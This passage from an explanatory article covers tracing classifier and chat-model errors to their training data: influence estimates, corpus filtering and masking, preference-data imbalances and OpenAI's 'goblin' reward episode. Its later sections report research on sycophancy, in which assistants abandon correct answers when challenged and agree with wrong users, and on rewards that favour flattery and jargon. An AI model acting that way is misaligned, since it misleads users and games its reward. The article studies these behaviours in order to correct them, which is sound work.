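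Editing the input shows that the model uses a feature, but not where it learned to use it. BERT, for example, was pretrained on a lot of other text before it was fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments, so it could have learned to use the feature from either. The most direct way to test whether the corpus is responsible is to change it and retrain the model.

In the invented film corpus, the developers could remove 48 of the 64 positive reviews that mention Spielberg, leaving 16 positive and 16 negative, and retrain the classifier. As a control, they would train another classifier after removing 48 positive reviews that don't mention him. If the first classifier labels the flagged sentence negative and the control still labels it positive, the imbalance caused the error. They should train each version several times, as Dixon and colleagues did.

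In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) retrained models on a larger scale to see whether associations in individual datasets persist in a model trained on several. They used 12 datasets in three groups, covering emotions, medical abstracts and the native language of people writing in English, with the same labels within each group. For each group, they trained a small language model on all the datasets together, on all but one, and on each one alone.

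They measured how closely each model had connected a keyword with a class. The model represents the keyword as one list of numbers and the class as another, and the measure starts from the cosine similarity of the two:

score(word, class) = sim(word, class) − lowest sim(word, any class)

If a word has similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 with three classes, its scores are 0.25, 0.05 and 0. Together, the scores for thousands of keywords form a kind of fingerprint of the model.

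The researchers then took the fingerprint of the model trained on all the datasets and subtracted the fingerprint of the model trained without one of them. In all 12 cases, the difference most resembled the fingerprint of a model trained on only the missing dataset. A dataset's associations were therefore still detectable in a model that had also learned from other data with the same labels.

This supports the idea behind corpus scanning, but it concerns whole datasets. The fingerprint mixes genuine associations with spurious ones, and the researchers did not test whether a particular word changed a particular answer. Their model had only 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a modern chat model. They also warn that a dataset the model never saw can produce a high match if it resembles the training data. The scores can still provide a first check that requires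 no new training, for anyone with access to a classifier's weights.

### Estimating the influence of each training example

Researchers can also ask how much a single training example affected an answer. Kabra, Robie and Branson, in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, define this influence by training two classifiers. One has the example with a positive label, the other has the same example with a negative label, and everything else is equal:

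influence of z on x = prediction for x with z labelled 1 − prediction for x with z labelled 0

Doing this for every example in a large corpus would take far too long. Training data attribution covers methods that estimate the influence without retraining, and many of them use gradients. A gradient lists how much the model's error on an example would change if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters θ a small step of size η against the gradient of the error L on a training example z:

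θ_new = θ − η × ∇L(z)

This step also changes the error on the flagged example x, by approximately:

L(x, θ_new) − L(x, θ) ≈ −η × ∇L(x) · ∇L(z)

The dot product of the two gradients therefore estimates the influence. If it is positive, training on z made the answer for x more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. To explain a wrong answer, developers calculate L(x) as though that answer were correct.

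For the word-counting classifier, the gradient is (p − y) multiplied by the word counts, where p is the predicted probability of "positive" and y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The flagged sentence has p = 0.6, and the answer to be explained is "positive", so y = 1 and p − y = −0.4. The table compares three training reviews that each contain "Spielberg" and "film" once and share no other words with the flagged sentence.

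| Label of the training review | Predicted probability of "positive" | Dot product with the flagged sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70% | 0.4 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.24 |
| Positive | 99% | 0.4 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.008 |
| Negative | 70% | −0.4 × 0.7 × 2 = −0.56 |

BM25 would give all three reviews the same score if they were equally long, because it ignores the labels and the model. According to the gradient estimate, the first review pushed the model toward the wrong answer 30 times as strongly as the second did, and the third pushed the model away from it.

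But the second review's tiny value may be misleading. The model now classifies this review almost perfectly and has little left to learn from it, but may have learned a lot from it earlier in training. Many methods therefore save the model at several stages of training and add up the dot products from those stages. They also have to compress the gradients, because each gradient contains one number for every parameter.

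### Documents that resemble an output and documents that influenced it

Kabra and colleagues compared resemblance with influence. They used 12 classifiers that recognise fruit-fly behaviours, such as jumping or walking backwards, in video. For each behaviour, they estimated the real influence of 760 training examples on 1,140 test examples by changing labels and retraining. They then checked how well measures that need less computation identified the influential pairs.

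Plain distance between the examples' features had an average AUC of 0.72, while a measure that counted how often the classifiers' simple rules disagreed about two examples reached 0.90. Plain distance also counts differences between video clips that don't matter for deciding whether a fly is jumping. These classifiers are very different from language models, but a text search has the same problem if it ranks reviews by topic when the fault lies in their length.

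*Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek et al., 2022) compared gradient methods with BM25 at finding the training examples that state a fact a language model has produced. BM25 found them more reliably, although it had no access to the model.

Chang and colleagues (2024) improved the gradient method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. BM25 was still better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the gradient method was better at finding examples that changed the model's prediction. Some of these influential examples did not contain the fact but strengthened a general expectation, such as which names are common. The influential examples and the passages stating the fact overlapped more in larger models trained on more text.

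A corpus scan has to use resemblance to find candidate features. Influence estimates can then show whether documents with a feature pushed the model towards the error. In the film example, no single review is likely to have much influence, so the developers should add up the estimates for all 80 reviews that mention Spielberg and compare the total with the total for 80 similar reviews that don't mention him.

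Kabra and colleagues also use influential examples to choose a remedy. If these examples are mislabelled, the developers should correct the labels. If no training example has much influence on the error, the corpus probably lacks examples like the misclassified one. If many correctly labelled examples from both classes have a strong influence, the classifier may be missing a feature it needs to tell the classes apart.

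### Deciding whether the use is wrong

Once the developers know that the model uses a feature, they have to decide whether it should. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes three definitions of "spurious correlation" in language research. Some researchers mean a correlation that exists for no good reason, some mean one that fails in new contexts, and Gardner and colleagues mean every correlation between a single word and a label.

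The last definition has the practical advantage of needing no human judgement, since it counts any word that passes the z-test as a fault in the data. Wang and Culotta instead ask people to judge each word. They call a word's relationship with the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help decide the label, as one would for "enjoyable" but not for "spielberg".

Their annotations show how much the choice matters. They took the words with the largest weights in four classifiers and had people judge them:

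| Corpus | Spurious words | Genuine words | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 34% |
| Kindle book reviews | 119 | 100 | 54% |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 35% |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 62% |

If the developers of the film classifier treated every strong word as a fault, they would discard about two genuine words for every spurious one. Judging each word individually seems clearly better for a classifier that people want to use. Gardner and colleagues' rule suits tests of language understanding better.

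Judging thousands of words by hand takes time, so Wang and Culotta tried to automate part of it. For each sentence with a given word, their program removes the word and looks for the most similar context elsewhere in the corpus. It matched "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive. It matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with "it's rare to see a movie that", and these had opposite labels. If y is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one, the estimated effect of a word is:

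effect = average of (y of the sentence − y of its closest match)

The program combined this figure with others, such as how similar the matches were, and learned from 200 to 300 words that people had judged. Given one spurious word and one that was not, it correctly identified the spurious one in 66% to 82% of cases, depending on the corpus. That is accurate enough to decide which words people should look at first, but not to replace human judgment. Many of its mistakes involved rare words with no close match in the corpus.

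### Filtering out examples

The developers can correct the data if the feature is over-represented and the model uses it but shouldn't. Dixon and colleagues did so by adding harmless examples. Removing examples looks easier because it needs no new text.

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, turned the z-statistic into a filter. They chose features that should not decide the label, including single words, pairs of neighbouring words, the length of the second sentence and how many words the two sentences share. The filter then builds a new corpus in batches:

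1. It calculates the z-statistic of every feature for every label in the examples accepted so far.
2. For each label, it marks the 20 features with the highest values.
3. It rejects any example in the next batch that has one of the features marked for its label, and accepts the rest.
4. It recalculates the statistics and repeats the process until no examples are left.

The researchers trained BERT on the result and tested it on ordinary SNLI examples and on SNLI-hard. SNLI-hard contains only test examples that a model got wrong when it saw just the second sentence, so the usual clues don't help. They also trained the language model GPT-2 to write new examples and put these through the filter.

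| Training data | Examples | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Filtered corpus | 127,000 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Filtered corpus and generated examples, original size | 549,000 | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| Filtered corpus and generated examples, full size | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |
| Original corpus and filtered generated examples | 1,142,000 | 90.7% | 81.8% |

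Filtering alone discarded 77% of the corpus. A model trained on the rest scored more than five points lower on ordinary examples and almost no higher on the hard ones, probably because the loss of data cancelled out the benefit of filtering. When generated examples restored the corpus to its original size, the gain on SNLI-hard was two points.

Adding filtered examples to the untouched corpus avoided the loss on ordinary examples. It also raised the score on SNLI-hard from 80.3% to 81.8%, but part of that gain came from having more data, since a model trained on an equally large corpus with ordinary generated examples scored 80.9%. The generator, GPT-2, had learned the same associations from SNLI, and the filter rejected about 85% of its output until the researchers trained GPT-2 to avoid those associations.

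Filtering also causes a problem when a feature almost determines the label. Gardner and colleagues point out that a filter could remove nearly every SNLI example that contains "nobody". The model would then have no chance to learn what the word means.

### Editing examples

Developers can also make new training examples with counterfactual edits, by changing a few words of an existing example and relabeling the result. Gardner and colleagues found that whether this removes an imbalance depends mainly on the share of edits that change the label.

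Suppose 80% of the reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, and the editors change other words but leave his name. If the edits reverse the label of half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, the share of positives among the edited reviews is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. If every edit reverses the label, the share is 20%, so the edited set is as unbalanced as the original, but in the opposite direction.

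They checked this on two sets of edited data. In BoolQ, a corpus of yes-or-no questions, the typical word had a label change in 43% of the edits, and almost all the significant associations disappeared. In the film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were no better balanced than the originals. Training on equal numbers of original and edited reviews would balance a word like "Spielberg", because 80% and 20% average to 50%. But this works only for words that the editors leave unchanged, and the editors' habits can introduce new associations.

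### Deleting or masking words

The most obvious correction is to hide the word from the model. Wang and Culotta removed words from their classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They measured the effect on sentences where the spurious word misleads the classifier, such as a negative sentence about Spielberg, and on sentences where it helps. The largest gains on the first kind were 20 to 30 points, depending on the corpus. For the two sets of reviews, performance on the second kind fell by about 20 points.

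Correcting the data can lower overall accuracy, because sentences where the feature points to the right label are usually more common than sentences where it misleads. The classifier had been right about those more common sentences partly for a bad reason, but users still see more mistakes. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A website might accept a few more missed insults if it stopped deleting harmless comments about gay people.

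Deleting a word works in a word-counting classifier because the word then has no weight. A model that has already learned from a lot of other text is harder to correct. Panda and colleagues replaced the identity terms in the Wikipedia comments with a neutral placeholder before training BERT. They also tried masking 30% of all words at random, and D-BIAS, which masks the identity terms and the words that often accompany them. The table shows averages over five training runs, measured on the template sentences.

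| Words masked in training | Accuracy | Mean false positive rate across terms | Spread between terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 7.3% | 23.9 |
| Identity terms | 95.8% | 7.7% | 24.2 |
| Random 30% of words | 96.0% | 7.7% | 23.8 |
| Identity terms and accompanying words | 96.6% | 1.8% | 6.5 |

Masking only the identity terms did not help. Panda and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned from earlier text which words go with "gay". Words such as "homophobia" and "sexuality" stayed in the toxic comments, so BERT could connect them with toxicity and extend the connection to "gay" when that word appeared in the test. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

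D-BIAS finds the accompanying words by calculating the normalised PMI between each word and each identity term, then masks every word that scores above a threshold. The researchers picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy on separate data. The masked words for "gay" include several insults, which are real evidence of toxicity. Masking them could have made the classifier miss abuse, but its accuracy on ordinary comments fell only from 98.4% to 98.1%, while the mean false positive rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%.

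Before the correction, BERT flagged practically every harmless sentence containing "gay". Afterwards, it still flagged many of them, and the paper gives two different figures for how many, 18% and 38%.

Deleting the obvious words can help. In a second task, BERT identified people's occupations from short biographies, and it was more reliable for men in some occupations and for women in others. Replacing names and pronouns reduced the typical gap between men and women from 14.5 to 10.3 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy. D-BIAS reduced it further, to 8.8 points, but lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.4%. Developers should therefore test the simple deletion first and repeat the counterfactual edits afterwards, because they can't tell from the corpus alone whether it worked.

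### How much balancing is enough

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that correcting the data can ever remove all spurious correlations. They describe an arms race in which researchers balance datasets more and more aggressively while larger models learn the ever smaller correlations that remain.

Their example of too little balancing is a corpus of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could learn what "not" means, but it could also memorise the four phrases. It would then wrongly label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

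The developers could also balance pairs of words, by adding enough negative examples that contain phrases such as "very good". But the same argument then applies to groups of three or more words. Once every combination up to the length of the longest document is balanced, each document is equally likely to have either label, and the model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

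This is a strong argument against trying to balance everything, but a corpus scan starts from one error and is meant to correct only the few features behind it. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models handle new data.

Wu and colleagues' results support that concession. Their corrected version of MNLI raised BERT's average score on a varied set of difficult tests from 71.2% to 75.4%. Stronger models gained less, with average improvements across five tests of 2.3 points for a medium-sized RoBERTa and 1.1 for a much larger ALBERT. The larger models may have relied less on the features that the filter targeted, or they may have learned subtler ones that it missed, as Schwartz and Stanovsky would predict.

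Their other objection is that balancing can remove knowledge that a model should have. People usually leave much of the context unstated, so a reader needs sensible default assumptions. For example, most people are happy to receive a gift, and a model that has learned this will be right more often than one that hasn't, even though some gifts are unwelcome. They would prefer to keep such associations, give models more context, and let models decline to answer or ask the user when the context is insufficient.

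A model that had to predict a film's reception from the director alone could reasonably base its guess on Spielberg's name. But "Spielberg's dullest film in years" states an opinion, and the name should not outweigh it. The developers can correct this error by adding negative reviews that mention Spielberg, without removing every trace of the association. They can then check with further edits that "dullest" now determines the answer.

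## Scanning the data and rewards behind chat models

For chat models, a corpus scan can use the preferred and rejected responses in preference data as its two classes.

### How a preference becomes a score

A reward model trained on such pairs gives each response a single score, r. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, set out the usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

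P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The film classifier used the same function, but here its input is the difference between two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. Training the chat model with these scores then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the pairs, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

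This process can amplify a small imbalance in the pairs. Suppose people choose a response with a list 56% of the time when the other response has none. A reward model that learned this exactly would add about 0.24 to the score of any response with a list. A chat model could then raise its score by putting a list in every answer, including the many where people would have chosen plain prose.

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same request, so a feature can't look suspicious merely because it is common in discussions of one topic. Length and lists can still confound each other. A pair also provides no evidence about lists if both responses have one or neither does. Developers therefore look at pairs where only one response has the feature and check how far the win rate of responses with the feature is from 50%.

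The person choosing may have weighed correctness, safety, clarity and politeness, but the data records only the choice. Oprea and Bâra studied HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. They found that single features such as length had weak effects and that combinations of features also influenced what reward models learned. Counting one feature at a time can miss these combinations.

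### Does preference data favour flattery?

Chat models often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the user answered a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes apologised for correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in preference data.

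They took 15,000 pairs from the part of HH-RLHF that concerns helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The result for each feature was a number φ, which was 1, 0 or −1 depending on which response had more of it. A regression then estimated all the effects together:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ α_i φ_i))

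The weight α_i measures the effect of feature i when the other features are equal. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. The prior served a similar purpose to the imaginary word counts that Monroe and colleagues used.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it was not trained on, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although its exact rank depended on the details of the analysis. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

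Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy. But if most users in the data had correct beliefs, people could have preferred responses that agreed with the user because those responses were accurate, not because they were flattering.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, used a broader definition. They studied requests for personal advice, which often have no correct answer, and counted behaviours that protect the user's self-image:

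- Validation means reassuring users about their feelings or views.
- Indirectness means giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance.
- Framing means accepting the assumptions behind a question without challenging them.

On average across 11 language models, 72% of responses to open-ended requests were validating, compared with 22% of people's responses. The models were indirect in 84% of responses, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for people.

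The researchers then compared preferred and rejected responses in two sets of preference data. One had 1,445 requests for advice from three collections, and the other had 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Data | Behaviour | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | Validation | 38% | 33% |
| Requests for advice | Indirectness | 58% | 54% |
| Requests for advice | Framing | 18% | 19% |
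| HH-RLHF | Validation | 5% | 4% |
| HH-RLHF | Indirectness | 47% | 41% |
| HH-RLHF | Framing | 55% | 55% |

Validation and indirectness were significantly more common in the preferred responses, but the differences were small. Among the requests for advice, validating responses were preferred in 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.33), or about 54%, of cases. The base rate in preference data is 50%, so the lift is 1.07. This is a weak association, even though the highest possible lift is only 2.

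The models accepted the user's framing much more often than people did, but framing was about equally common in both classes. These collections, at least, had no imbalance from which a model could have learned this habit.

In the preference data, neither study separated users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta did so in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), which defines sycophancy as agreement where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They had a language model judge whether each claim a user made was valid and rate each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgment of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

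They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted between responses that usually came from different models. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to study diverse values. The last column of the table excludes ties and is calculated from the other figures.

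| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Share won by the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps weak, but that is partly because so many pairs tied. When two responses in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time.

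The gaps also depended on whether the user was right:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about moral or personal matters | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about moral or personal matters | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people preferred agreement much more strongly when the user's claim was valid than when it was an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to invalid moral claims. The researchers conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

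Chatbot Arena is an important exception. Its largest published gap, 23 points, was for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where agreement is most likely to be flattery. Published categories only had to contain more than 100 comparisons. If this one had just over 100, the 95% interval for the gap would run from roughly 10 to 37 points, so the preference is probably real but may be much smaller than 23 points.

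All three studies used HH-RLHF, so comparing them helps show how much the results depend on the choice of feature. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Emotional validation was only one percentage point more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Agreement had a sizeable advantage when the user was right about a fact and a small one when the user was wrong about a moral question. The studies also used different samples and language models as judges, so the choice of feature may not explain the whole difference.

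Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may learn that agreement itself is rewarded. It would then also agree with users who are wrong. They suggest checking the balance of agreement and disagreement separately for valid and invalid claims before training.

### What reward models learn from the pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared imbalances in Skywork, a public collection of preference data, with the preferences of four reward models trained on it. The paper studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

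In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people chose the response with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other response had none. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The strength of this evidence depends on how many pairs differed in each feature. If there were 400 such pairs for each, z would be 6.2 for lists but only 1.8 for jargon, which could easily be chance.

The researchers then tested the models with counterfactual edits. A language model rewrote a response to add more of one feature, such as jargon. Rewriting can change other things too, so they had the result rewritten again without the added feature and compared the two rewritten versions. They did this for 100 requests per feature and asked three people to judge each pair.

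Having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with being chosen by the people (−0.12 on average) but positively with being chosen by the reward model (+0.36). On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of the pairs.

Lists had a much larger imbalance in the training data than jargon, but the reward models disagreed with human judges on only 12.6% of the list pairs, the lowest rate of any feature, because the judges liked lists too. They disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. A developer who ranked the features by their imbalance in the corpus would have investigated lists before jargon, although jargon was the more serious fault.

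The reward models chose the flattering version somewhat less often than people did. But three commercial chat models that the researchers used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers also use chat models to judge responses during training, so flattery could enter that way even if the human preferences were balanced.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and added it only to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models on these new pairs together with some ordinary ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

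However, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Every altered pair taught the model that the feature belongs in the worse response. This worked for jargon, which the models had liked too much, but it made them like lists less than people do. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by adding only enough harmless comments to restore the base rate. Chance may also explain part of the two increases, since they are small and each figure comes from 100 requests.

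### Whether chat models learn flattery from preferences

A reward model's preference may not carry over to the finished chat model, and the chat model may have had the habit before it was trained with the reward model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured sycophancy after each stage of training, using three families of small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions and most of the training data.

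The "base" version of a model has learned only to continue text. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, and then training on preferences. The researchers measured how often each version gave up a correct answer when challenged, shared an opinion the user had stated, or protected the user's self-image in the ways Cheng and colleagues describe.

| Behaviour | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
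|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Gives up a correct answer | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Gives up a correct answer | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Shares the user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Shares the user's opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
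| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increases in protecting the user's self-image came earlier, mostly during SFT. The base models already often accepted the user's framing. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that preferred responses accepted the user's framing no more often than rejected ones did.

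Yang and colleagues also scanned the training data, but with a feature inside the model instead of a word or a judge's label. For 450 questions in which a user stated an opinion, they recorded the model's activations for an answer that agreed with the user and for one that didn't. The average difference between the two gave them a direction in the activations. Adding this direction while the model was writing made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but had almost no effect on OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction.

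Preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so the feature was over-represented in the preferred class. Yet preference training usually added little to the models' sycophancy. SFT data scored about as high per example in SmolLM3, somewhat higher in Tülu 3 and somewhat lower in OLMo 3. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets.

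The highest-scoring datasets often contained words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction used for scoring may respond to a cheerful tone as well as to flattery. The measurements of the models' behaviour are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the direction.

Even so, the paper's evidence does not fully support its title. Much of the SFT data was written by other language models that had been trained on preferences. Those models could have learned flattery from that training and passed it on in their example responses. The results make it unlikely that the preference stage was the main cause of flattery in these three families, but they do not rule out human preferences as an earlier source. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

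After preference training, OLMo 3 went through a last stage of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks answers and rewards correct ones. During this stage, the rate at which the model shared the user's opinion rose by another 11.7 points, one of the largest changes. Yang and colleagues could not scan the data for this stage because the developers release only the prompts and rewards, not the responses the model wrote in training.

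### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Rewards can favour a feature even when no one has collected preference pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards from a language model that judged its responses against written criteria. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values changed the result in either direction. The experiment shows that written criteria can encourage inappropriate agreement, but not that they usually do.

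OpenAI traced a stranger habit, ChatGPT's increased use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", to a reward of this general kind. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar with them. The company began checking its responses for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem very worrying at the time.

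The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators compared groups of users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses. Part of the reason was the personality's instructions, which told the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange. But goblin mentions had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause.

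During reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses to the same task and receives a reward for each. OpenAI used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to responses with the words.

Both groups used the same task, so its topic does not confound the comparison. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference in scores or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the words. By chance, at least 16 out of 21 would favour the words slightly more than 1% of the time.

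Goblins also appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, where the Nerdy reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with those instructions to responses without them. It also described how the habit could reinforce itself. Responses that earn high rewards can become SFT examples, which make the next model more likely to use the same words.

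GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, which supported this explanation. The investigators then looked for related words and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, but they could tell only by reading the examples. A rule that removed every example containing an animal the model often mentioned would have removed good examples too.

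OpenAI found the source of the habit by comparing rewards, then searched the SFT data to see how far it had spread. Searching only the SFT data would have turned up the goblin examples but not the reward that encouraged them. Filtering out those examples would have left the reward in place, and it would have led to more.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training examples that contained the creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex against mentioning them.

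This is the company's own account, and it does not include the most direct test, training the same model with and without the reward. Goblin mentions fell after the company withdrew the personality, but this is weaker evidence because the playful instructions disappeared at the same time. Still, the comparison of rewards, the parallel growth in both settings and the later spread to GPT-5.5 all fit the same explanation.

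### Where "delve" comes from

OpenAI could compare individual rewards because it had its own training records. Outside researchers who want to explain an overused word usually have only the finished models. The best-known overused words are "delve" and "intricate", which are much more common in scientific writing produced with ChatGPT than in abstracts written by people.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) sets out several possible explanations for the model's overuse of words such as "delve". One is that the words were common in the text from which the model first learned to predict the next word. The model would then overuse them compared with scientific abstracts but not compared with its training corpus. Another is that people gave higher ratings to responses that contained them. Checking the first explanation requires counting the words in the original text, while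 checking the second requires comparing preferred and rejected responses.

According to a summary in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the original text, the model's design or its method of choosing words was responsible. Their comparisons of models were consistent with an effect of human feedback, but they left the question open.

A later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), tested human feedback more directly. Almost all the words researchers had identified as overused were more common in the output of Llama Instruct, a chat model, than in that of Llama Base, the version before chat training. In an experiment, people preferred texts that contained more of these words. The paper suggests that evaluators who skim unfamiliar text may take such words as a sign of quality. It notes that the people paid to give feedback often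 live in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" have come from the Global North, so whether developers hear that the word is a fault may depend partly on whom they ask.

The experiment shows that preferences could produce the habit, but the comparison of the two Llama models can't show that they did. Chat training normally includes SFT as well as learning from preferences, and either stage could have added the words. Yang and colleagues' results for sycophancy are a good reason to take SFT seriously as a possible cause. Measuring how often the words appear after each stage, as they did for sycophancy, would help to separate the stages' effects.

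Preference data may also encourage whole phrases. In *Social Sycophancy* (2025), an earlier version of their work, Cheng and colleagues counted word pairs in answers to requests for advice. The models used "might help" more often than people did. It appeared in 18% of the models' responses and 37% of GPT-4o's. The phrase is a typical sign of indirectness, which was slightly more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones.

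*Artificial Epanorthosis* extends the argument to epanorthosis, a rhetorical figure in which a writer corrects a statement for emphasis. The paper argues that if preference training can make single words more common, it can also make a whole construction more common. This is plausible, but the evidence the paper cites concerns words. A direct test would count the construction in preferred and rejected responses to the same requests, then compare how often the model uses it before and after preference training.

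## What a corpus scan cannot find

A corpus scan needs a feature that someone can name and documents to count it in. OpenAI had both when it searched for goblins. Other faults leave no recognisable feature in the data, come from documents that the search does not reach, or arise because the relevant documents were never written.

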